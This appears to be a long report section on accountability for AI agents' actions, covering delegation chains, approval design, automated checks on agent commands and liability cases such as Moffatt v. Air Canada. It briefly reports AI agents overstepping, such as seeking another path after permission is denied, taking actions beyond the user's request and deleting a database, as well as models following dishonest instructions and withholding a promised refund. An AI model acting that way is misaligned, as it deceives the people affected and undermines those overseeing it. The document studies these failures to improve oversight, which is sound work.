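An agent can pass part of its work to other agents, which may pass it on again. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that spreads one task over thousands of subagents. Afterwards, no one can easily reconstruct who decided what.

In their paper on delegation, Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind borrow another management term, the *zone of indifference*, for the range of instructions that a subordinate follows without critical thought. An agent usually complies with any request that its safety rules don't prohibit. If each agent in a chain does so, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass through all of them unquestioned. They recommend designing agents to notice an ambiguous request and challenge it or ask a person.

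It also defines delegation, whether to people or machines, as including a transfer of accountability. That is reasonable when the delegate is a person, but when it is a present-day agent, accountability can pass only to the person or company behind that agent. An organisation therefore needs a rule that identifies who that is.

A workable rule is that the owner of the process that starts a chain of actions answers for all of them, including those taken by subagents that didn't exist when the chain began. An agent may pass on only authority it holds, and no more than the next agent needs. Every action should be recorded with the name of the process that started it and the agent that requested it. A person should decide whether to take any irreversible step. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an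 email outside the firm.

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent queries a warehouse agent to check whether 400 chairs have arrived. The warehouse agent queries the delivery company's agent, which looks up the wrong order and confirms the delivery. The retailer pays for chairs it doesn't have. The owner of the purchasing process answers for the payment and has to get the money back. The owner of the warehouse process has to explain why its agent passed on the delivery company's claim as if someone had counted the chairs. The delivery company answers for the wrong information under its contract with the retailer.

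This rule is still needed even if a person approves every step. Huang points out that someone could approve 47 operations in a row without seeing where they lead, because the approver authorises a task but the harm comes from the whole sequence. In the chair example, each request for information was harmless, and only the owner of the purchasing process was responsible for the result.

### Who answers for the wrong supplier payment

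The manufacturer that paid £38,000 to a fraudster had no accountable owner. If it had named the head of accounts payable, he would have taken the real supplier's call, explained what happened and arranged the payment the firm still owed. He would have done this whoever was at fault, because the supplier shouldn't have to investigate the firm's internal arrangements.

Inside the firm, the main question is who could have prevented the payment, given what they knew and had the power to do. On the original facts, that was whoever let the agent change bank details without an outside check. If 60 suppliers change their details in a year and a call to each takes ten minutes, the calls would take ten hours of staff time. The designer of the approval screen also has to explain why it didn't show that the details were new. The finance manager should explain what she checked, but she followed the process.

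Small changes to the facts lead to different answers.

| Change to the facts | Who could have prevented the payment | Who mainly has to answer inside the firm |
|---|---|---|
| The screen warned that nobody had confirmed the new details, and the manager approved anyway | The manager | The manager, for the approval |
| The same warning appeared, but she had 400 payments to approve that day | Whoever set her workload | That person, and the owner if he knew |
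| She had reported the missing warning a month before, and the owner did nothing | The owner | The owner, for keeping a process he knew to be unsafe |
| An IT administrator gave the agent access to bank details without telling the owner | The administrator | The administrator, for the authority |
| The firm had blocked that access, but a fault in the software let the agent in | The software supplier | The contract manager, who has to pursue the supplier |
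| An employee phoned the number in the forged email to confirm the change | The employee, if the firm had trained her to use the old number | The employee, or whoever wrote the procedure if she had no such training |

These answers can overlap. In the software-fault case, the owner should still explain why a single fault was enough to lose the money. A second control, such as a two-day delay on payments to new accounts, might have given someone time to notice.

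The firm also should not blame people just because money is missing. If its employee had phoned the supplier's old number and a fraudster had taken over the line, everybody might have acted reasonably. The owner would still have to deal with the supplier and improve the check, but he would not deserve a reprimand.

### How the law makes bankers and executives answer

Financial regulators have faced a similar problem with large human organisations. After the 2008 crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament replaced the old rules with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and later covered most financial firms.

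Under this regime, a regulator must approve people before they take the most senior jobs, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but only if it shows that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Firms must also certify each year that certain less senior staff, including those who approve the use of trading algorithms, are fit for their work.

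Regulators have already applied the regime to a failure of outsourced technology. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready. He was responsible for supervising the company that wrote the software and ran the servers. A manager who relies on an AI vendor's assurances could face similar questions.

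The US took a different approach after Enron collapsed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the controls that produce the figures and confirm that they have evaluated those controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

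Because false certification is a crime only when done knowingly, an executive can defend herself by saying she didn't know. Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first to stand trial for it. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to a fraud of about $2.7 billion and testified that he had taken part. He said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. He later lost a civil case brought by shareholders.

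The British duty to take reasonable steps is a better model for the owner of an automated process than a rule that depends on actual knowledge. An owner is safer under a knowledge rule if she doesn't check the process, but the British duty makes that failure a fault in itself. British regulators have penalised few senior managers so far, though, so it is hard to measure how much the regime has changed behaviour.

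The American certificate has an advantage too, because signing every quarter forces executives to look at the controls again. An organisation can combine the two by giving the owner a standing duty to take reasonable steps and having her confirm each quarter that the record is accurate, the permissions are still needed and the off switch works.

### Vague goals and dishonest results

An owner also has to answer for the goal she gives an agent, because a vague goal can let her benefit from cheating without asking for it. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Across 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, they gave people tasks in which cheating earned them more money.

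In the main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the numbers themselves were honest. Among those who had a machine report for them and had to write explicit rules for it, such as what to report when the die showed a two, about 75% were honest. Others only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, so they could get the machine to lie without specifying a lie. Between 12% and 16% of them were honest.

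The researchers also found that language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out an openly dishonest instruction, even though the humans earned money by complying. Specific instructions not to cheat reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

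The stakes were small and cheating in the die-roll task carried no penalty, so an employee who could lose her job might behave better. The experiments also did not test whether naming an owner would reduce cheating, but they do suggest that organisations should be wary of goals such as "maximise profit". The Claude Opus 4.6 agent that promised a refund and then withheld it in a simulated business had been told to maximise its bank balance.

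For this reason the written record should quote the goal the agent was given. If a sales director tells an agent to "keep cancellations as low as possible" and it misleads customers about how to cancel, it should not be a defence that she never asked it to lie. She chose a goal that rewarded lying and could have added a rule against it.

### Calling an agent an employee

Some companies blur responsibility by giving AI agents names and job titles. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% worked at organisations that listed AI agents on charts of their staff or workflows, and 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

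The researchers then ran an experiment in which managers reviewed job descriptions or budgets containing planted errors. The documents were identical, but according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, some managers were told that an AI tool had produced them, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main results. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already had agents on their charts. In that group, those who believed they were reviewing an AI employee's work caught 16% fewer errors than those reviewing an AI tool's work, a fall of 7 percentage points, which implies a drop from about 44% of the errors to 37%. They also asked for further review 44% more often, a rise of 22 percentage points. The 16%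 figure on monitoring that the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reported comes from the same research, so it is not independent evidence.

Participants in research by Wiles and colleagues assigned about 9 points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. The researchers call this an "accountability wedge" because people see the agent as responsible, though only people can be held to account. One manager told them that a mistake is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Another manager's colleagues blamed an agent named Kevin for errors, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*.

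The rise in requests for review helps only if the next reviewer finds the errors that the first one missed. Requests also depend heavily on their cost. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports that 98% of managers in the control group asked for another review when it was free, and 45% when it carried a cost. If a company makes escalation free, nearly everything may go to a second person, who may assume that the first one has read it.

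The manuscript is marked preliminary, and its main finding rests on a subgroup. SUCCESS reports 813 reliable responses. If 23% of those came from firms with agents on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label. Differences between groups that small can easily arise by chance, especially when the sample as a whole shows no effect. These firms also tended to be larger and keener on AI, so the label may have mattered because their managers already trusted AI, not because of the chart.

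Even so, a company loses very little by acting on the result. It can leave the agent off the staff chart and list it under its owner's name, as "supplier payments, head of accounts payable". A manager who finds an error then knows who to call.

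## Making human approval a real check

A named approver can answer for an action only if she was able to judge it. If she couldn't understand the command on her screen and the queue left her no time to ask questions, she approved it without judging it. Guidance from the EDPS (2025), the data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person doesn't by itself improve outcomes and shouldn't serve to "deflect accountability".

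### What an approval has to contain

An approval counts as a decision only if the approver has enough time, the right information, the competence to use it and the power to refuse, and records their reasons.

An error that triggers no warning is hard to find without taking time to look for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a silent defect, meaning code that was wrong but passed the checks provided. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair, so five more minutes on the other tasks might not have resolved their defects.

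Having time to review an action doesn't help if the screen leaves out what the approver needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the missing fact may also lie outside the action. The changed bank details in the forged-invoice case are an example. A better screen would show in plain words what the action would do, any recent change to the records behind it, and whether the action could be undone.

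*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a clearer display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

A competent approver knows the subject of the decision. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A firm should therefore choose someone who knows supplier accounts to approve changes to them, even if a colleague is better at using the agent.

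The approver must also be free to refuse. Fox Rothschild (2025), a law firm summarising the EU regulator's guidance, includes acting "without fear of repercussions" among the conditions for effective oversight. A manager whose bonus depends on clearing the approval queue doesn't meet that condition. The system must also enforce a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another path after a user denies permission. If the approver refuses a payment to a new account, the system should freeze the invoice until a person reopens it. Otherwise, the agent may try to pay the suspected fraudster another way.

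A useful record of reasons can be one sentence, such as "Rang the number in the 2023 contract; their accounts office confirmed the new details." An investigator can see from it what the approver relied on, but couldn't from the word "approved" alone. Writing it takes about a minute, so an organisation can ask an approver to do it three times a day, but hardly 200 times.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

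Anthropic's Claude Code has traditionally asked its user for permission before many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this with an automated check that reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, but the automated check's rate stayed flat.

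In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused nothing else would approve 99.9%. People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different feature. The difference between the two rates suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command, but only the experiment measured whether they noticed a threat.

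Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the automated check the default for many customers from 14 August. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code they did not own, and had little to lose by approving a harmful command. An engineer protecting her own company's database would presumably check more carefully. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the automated check would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

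The company's data from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. But users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical. The results are good evidence that quick approvals of routine commands catch little, but they don't establish how well a careful person would do with ten minutes to review an action and a phone to make enquiries.

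### Accepting a wrong answer

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow the machine when it is wrong. The silent defects tested for the first kind, because the code containing them had passed its checks. Participants who missed a defect rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases.

Shaw and Nave (2026) studied the second kind in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer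 on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to the assistant answered 71% correctly when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time, compared with 73.2% across all three experiments. Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, even though about half its answers were wrong.

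Many people make the same mistake unaided, so not everyone who gave the assistant's wrong answer was deferring to it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. One weakness is that the participants were solving brain-teasers, with no money or data at risk. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that much of the research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

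In the third experiment, people rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, up from 20%, when they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so it is unclear which one helped. Feedback is more promising for an employer, because approvers rarely learn whether what they approved was sound.

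When people had only 30 seconds per puzzle, they followed wrong answers about as often as before, but those who rejected the assistant's answer were more likely to get the puzzle wrong themselves. An approver in a rush may sense that something is wrong but not work out what it is.

### How many dangerous actions get through

Suppose an agent sends a reviewer 200 approval prompts a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. She will see one dangerous prompt every five days on average, or 50 over 250 working days. If she stops 13.6% of them, she will refuse about seven and approve about 43.

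She would do worse if she answered all 200 prompts in one sitting. If she stopped 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the other 150, she would stop only 8% overall. An automated check that stopped 89% would let one through about every 45 days.

Now suppose the organisation groups the 200 steps into ten plans. Reviewing each step for ten seconds took the reviewer 33 minutes a day, so she can give each plan more than three minutes in the same time. Assume that the plans contain the same number of dangerous actions, that each one is visible in its plan, and that the agent can't depart from the plan. Assume also that she now notices half of the dangerous actions, which is somewhat better than the 39% of silent defects that people resolved in the programming study. One dangerous action would then get through every ten days, or 25 a year.

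The result depends heavily on whether the danger is visible. If only a quarter of the dangerous actions appear in the plans, she stops half of that quarter, or 12.5%, and the organisation is slightly worse off than before.

Showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they take more care over each one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these excessive actions. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they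 were asked about.

Selection may explain part of that gap, because people who objected most strongly to an action could choose "never" and so didn't see the prompt. But the group with standing rules also blocked fewer of the excessive actions overall, even counting the automatic blocks. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions without making anyone better prepared for them. Yan judged the actions by the assigned task, not by what each person wanted, so some people may have allowed the extra $12 travel insurance because they liked it.

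### Approving plans instead of steps

The main argument for approving a plan is that a person can see where the steps lead. Deleting a table may look alarming on its own but sensible as the last step of a migration, or the reverse. Huang describes software tools that ask the user to approve the desired end state before the agent writes any code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, also suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start.

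A plan describes what the agent intends to do, but the agent may later read something that changes its course. The approval should cover a list of permitted actions, systems and amounts, and software should enforce that list. If the agent needs anything else, it has to stop and ask. An approved plan to "update supplier records" should not cover a change of bank details unless the plan names the supplier and the new account.

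Security researchers call it "approval laundering" when a system executes a different action from the one the user approved. To prevent this, the system should store the exact payment or command that the approver saw and refuse to run anything else under that approval.

### A second approver, or a delay

A second approver helps less than most people would expect if the first is poor. If two approvers each stop 13.6% of dangerous actions and make mistakes independently, together they stop about 25%. If they share a false belief, as Citibank's three approvers did, the second adds almost nothing.

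A second approver is much more useful when they check different evidence from the first. One employee might compare a supplier's new bank details with the invoice while another telephones the supplier. Neither should see the other's conclusion before reaching their own, because the second may check less carefully if a colleague has already agreed. Using two approvers doubles the staff time, so it suits a change of bank details or the deletion of a backup better than an ordinary payment.

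A delay before execution lets people correct a decision after the pressure to make it has passed. It also gives somebody better informed than the approver a chance to intervene. If the manufacturer had notified the supplier at its old email address and held the first payment to the new account for two days, the supplier could have reported the fraud. A delay without notice achieves little, because nobody has a reason to look again.

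When waiting for approval is dangerous, the organisation has to rely on reversing the action instead. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints and rollback so that developers don't have to catch every problem beforehand.

### Samples and planted errors

For reversible actions, a person can check a sample after the event. Out of 200 actions a day, she might examine ten for three minutes each. This gives her only a 5% chance of seeing any particular action, so it is a poor defence against a single disaster. It works better against a persistent fault, because she has more chances to find it each day. If a fault affects one action in ten, she has a 96% chance of sampling at least one example within three days, though she still has to recognise it.

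Sampling measures the agent's errors. To measure the approver's errors, the organisation occasionally inserts a false request that ought to fail, such as an invoice with an altered account number, and records whether the approver refuses it. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The false request must be unable to execute even if approved, and the approver should learn the result straight away.

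Planted errors may also keep people alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with alertness fading quickly once things seem to be working. Experience of particular failures might help too. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. Users who had met a given failure before rated it easier to notice than users who hadn't. Because these ratings are opinions rather than test results, they give a reason to plant severe errors but don't prove that doing so works.

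A handful of planted errors is enough to expose a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but showing that a reviewer is good takes more. Someone who catches 20 out of 20 probably catches at least 86% of errors of that sort. At one planted error a week, that test takes about five months, and it doesn't show how well the reviewer catches errors that nobody thought to plant. Some staff will dislike the tests, but less so if the organisation tells them in advance and responds to a poor result by changing the workload or the screen before blaming the person.

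### Automated checks that call a person

An automated check can examine every action without getting tired and send only the doubtful ones to a human reviewer, so a larger share of the actions she sees are dangerous. If the check flags 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones (the 1% is assumed), she reviews about two actions a day instead of 200, and around one in 12 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000.

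Sending the actions an automated check blocks to a human reviewer can fail badly if the reviewer can overrule the check with one click. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 commands, and the testers stopped only 137 of those. If the check had sent all 937 to testers who behaved the same way, they would have approved 800, and the combined system would have stopped 13% of the dangerous commands, far fewer than the check alone. In one arm of Yan's experiment, a model referred ten actions to the participants, including all seven excessive ones, and the participants approved 46.1% of the excessive actions.

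An escalated action needs a different procedure from an ordinary approval prompt. It should stay blocked until the approver has seen why the check blocked it and has given a reason or outside evidence for releasing it. Some actions should have no override. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which is sensible only if the user treats those blocks as a warning and does not go back to approving prompts out of habit.

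Buyers should also ask how much human review a system needs to be reliable enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 cases per 1,000.

### Signs that approval has become routine

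*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. An organisation that takes a long run of approvals as proof that its agent is safe might relax the controls just as reviewers stop reading what they approve. It can check its logs for signs of this, though each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What may be happening | Innocent explanation |
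|---|---|---|
| Approvals take less time than reading the screen | Nobody is reading it | The approver studied the case beforehand |
| Refusals come mostly at the start of a shift | Attention is fading | Riskier requests arrive in the morning |
| The recorded reasons are identical | The approver is pasting them | The cases really are alike |
| Staff create more "always allow" rules | They are avoiding the prompts | The rules cover harmless actions |
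| Planted errors get through | The check isn't working | The planted errors were unrealistic |

Claude Code's users clearly show the fourth sign. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Many of those users may have been working on copies they could safely lose, but their employers would need to check.

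If the signs persist, the organisation should cut the number of requests, give approvers more time or stop counting the approval as a safeguard. An approval that stops almost nothing does not reduce a payment process's exposure, so the owner should set the cap as if there were no approval step.

### Safety, or someone to blame?

Anthropic's figures are also a strong argument against human approval. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, the testers stopped six. Adding their review to the automated check would have raised the share stopped from 89% to 89.6%. If there were 200 prompts a day and one in 1,000 was dangerous, a reviewer who performed like the testers would spend half an hour every working day to stop one extra dangerous action about every three and a half years. She would also be on record as having approved every dangerous action that she and the check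 both missed. Green makes a similar complaint, that human oversight makes a flawed system look respectable.

For routine commands, then, an automated check seems the better choice, provided it doesn't block too much useful work. But the experiment only tested judgement of commands where the danger was visible in the text. A request to change a supplier's bank details looks the same whether it is honest or forged. An automated check limited to the email can't distinguish the two, but a person can ring the supplier to find out.

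Some approvals are also mainly about accepting a risk rather than spotting errors. Before a firm publishes an accusation or cancels a grant, someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies the harm the action may do. An automated check can find a missing document, but it can't accept that risk on the firm's behalf.

Osmani takes a middle position. He would leave the individual steps to agents because they produce more than anyone can review, as He et al. found at the company they studied. People should set the constraints, decide how much output to sample and make sure the audit evidence is good enough. Before finished work leaves the loop, a person should also decide whether to ship it, block it, narrow it or add a safeguard. That person must be able to explain what changed, why it was safe and what happens if the decision is wrong. Osmani suggests keeping a record with each codebase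 that lists the checks, the evidence and who accepted the change.

The evidence on prompts mostly supports him, but a check at the end of a task can come too late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because some errors are irreversible and reviewing the output doesn't reliably catch them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, in the middle of a routine task, so reviewing the finished work could not have prevented the deletion.

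The two views are compatible if people approve specific high-stakes actions instead of whole tasks. Deleting live data, widening access or paying a new account affects people outside the task whenever it happens, so a person should approve or reject each of these actions separately, even at step 12 of 40. Anthropic also still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

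Individual approval is practical for these actions because there are so few. Suppose caps, backups and automated checks make 197 of the 200 daily actions safe enough to run without approval, and the other three are reserved for a person. At 15 minutes each, those three take 45 minutes a day, only slightly longer than clicking hurriedly through all 200. If they contain nearly all of the danger, the approver should refuse about one in 15. That is about one a week, often enough to give her a good reason to keep reading the requests.

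## Who is liable when an automated action does harm

Even a careful approver will sometimes let a harmful action through, and the person it harms will want compensation. She will usually claim first against the organisation that used the agent, because she knows its name and it probably has money. If that claim fails, or the organisation wants someone else to share the cost, the next claim may be against an employee, the supplier of the agent or the developer of the model inside it.

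Some claims don't depend on AI. When the manufacturer paid £38,000 to a fraudster, the real supplier had to show only that it had delivered the goods under a contract and hadn't been paid, not that anyone had been careless. Other claims are harder. The table gives the usual position in countries such as England, Canada, Singapore and the US, where judges develop much of this law case by case.

| Defendant | What the claimant usually has to prove | Where the claim often fails |
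|---|---|---|
| The organisation that used the agent | It broke a contract, or it owed her a duty of care and its carelessness caused her loss | She had no dealings with it, or it took reasonable care |
| Its employee | The employee was careless and personally owed her a duty | The employee acted only for the employer, or can't pay |
| The supplier of the agent | The product was defective, or the supplier was careless | She has no contract with the supplier and lost only money |
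| The model developer | The same, and the fault lay in the model | Somebody else chose the instructions, tools and permissions |

### The fare that Air Canada's chatbot got wrong

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund. A representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

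In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

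Moffatt still had to prove *negligent misrepresentation*, which has five elements. The airline must have owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement. Moffatt must have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found a duty because Moffatt was the airline's customer. He thought the reliance was reasonable because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

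The decision's reasoning is thinnest on carelessness. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of the chatbot, and Rivers didn't discuss how anyone had tested or monitored it. He seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to justify it, so a company with good test records might have done better. Air Canada also relied on the contract terms in its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy.

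Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, C$812.02 in total. He appears to have made two mistakes in adding up the fares. The tickets cost C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and would have cost C$969.48 at the reduced rate, not C$979.48, so Moffatt probably got C$20 too little.

The decision doesn't bind any court. Rivers decided the case on written submissions from a customer without a lawyer and an airline represented by an employee. In a message to other legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Business Law Today also notes that it isn't a court ruling, but considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, seems right to describe it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed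 tools. Another company might win a similar case by proving that it took care, but blaming the chatbot would probably work no better than it did for Air Canada.

### Why an agent's act counts as its user's

In the older, legal sense, an "agent" is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and can make contracts that bind the principal. Software cannot be an agent in this sense because it has no legal personality and can't agree to anything. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

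The difference matters when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose one of the retailer's buyers has authority to order 400 chairs and orders 4,000. The retailer may be able to refuse the contract, unless it led the seller to believe she could order that many. If it does refuse, the seller could sue the buyer for claiming an authority she lacked. If software had placed the order, the seller would have nobody else to sue, so allowing the retailer to disown the order would leave the seller with the whole loss.

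Legislators have mostly made users responsible for the contracts their software forms. Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also recognises such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The uniform act gives people some protection against their own mistakes. A customer who types 40 instead of 4 may be able to cancel if the software gave her no chance to correct the mistake and she reports it promptly.

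In July 2024 the UN's commission on trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. The parties to a contract can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on an action if it knew, or should have known, that the party using the system couldn't reasonably have expected it. A customer who persuades a dealer's chatbot to sell him a new car for $1 would probably lose under this rule.

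In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court applied ordinary contract law to a similar problem. After a glitch at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, B2C2's trading program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, and upheld the trades because he hadn't known of any mistake. The dissenting judge asked instead whether a reasonable trader would have recognised an obvious error.

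The majority's test suits software that follows fixed rules. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) warns that the test may be hard to apply to an AI agent, which can make choices that no programmer considered. The dissenting judge's test would work better for agents, though businesses would be less sure which contracts a court would uphold.

These rules concern contracts, but California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies a similar principle to harm. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a warehouse's AI agent drives a forklift into a visitor, the warehouse can't defend itself by saying that the agent chose the route. The visitor still has to prove the rest of the case, and the warehouse can still argue that the accident was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that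 the visitor was partly to blame.

### Employees and contractors

An employee who carelessly injures someone can be personally liable. Her employer is normally liable too if she did it in the course of her work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is *vicarious liability*, and claimants usually pursue the employer because it is more likely to be able to pay. In the forged-invoice case, the supplier could hardly have sued the finance manager, since its contract was with her firm. Some professionals also have duties of their own, and the lawyers who filed invented citations were held responsible for breaching theirs.

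Vicarious liability is less useful to someone harmed by an unattended loop. It makes an employer answer for an employee's wrong, and software can't commit a wrong in law. If no employee was careless, the claimant has to show that the organisation itself was careless, for example by giving the agent too much access or failing to monitor it. The internal record of who owns the process may help her prove this, but it doesn't change what the organisation owes her.

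English law sometimes also makes an organisation liable for a contractor's carelessness. In July 2000 Annie Woodland, aged ten, suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Essex. A contractor had supplied the teacher and the lifeguard. The education authority argued that it wasn't responsible for their negligence, because vicarious liability doesn't normally extend to independent contractors. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the authority owed Annie a *non-delegable duty*. It could delegate the lesson, but if the contractor's staff were careless, the authority itself was in breach of its duty.

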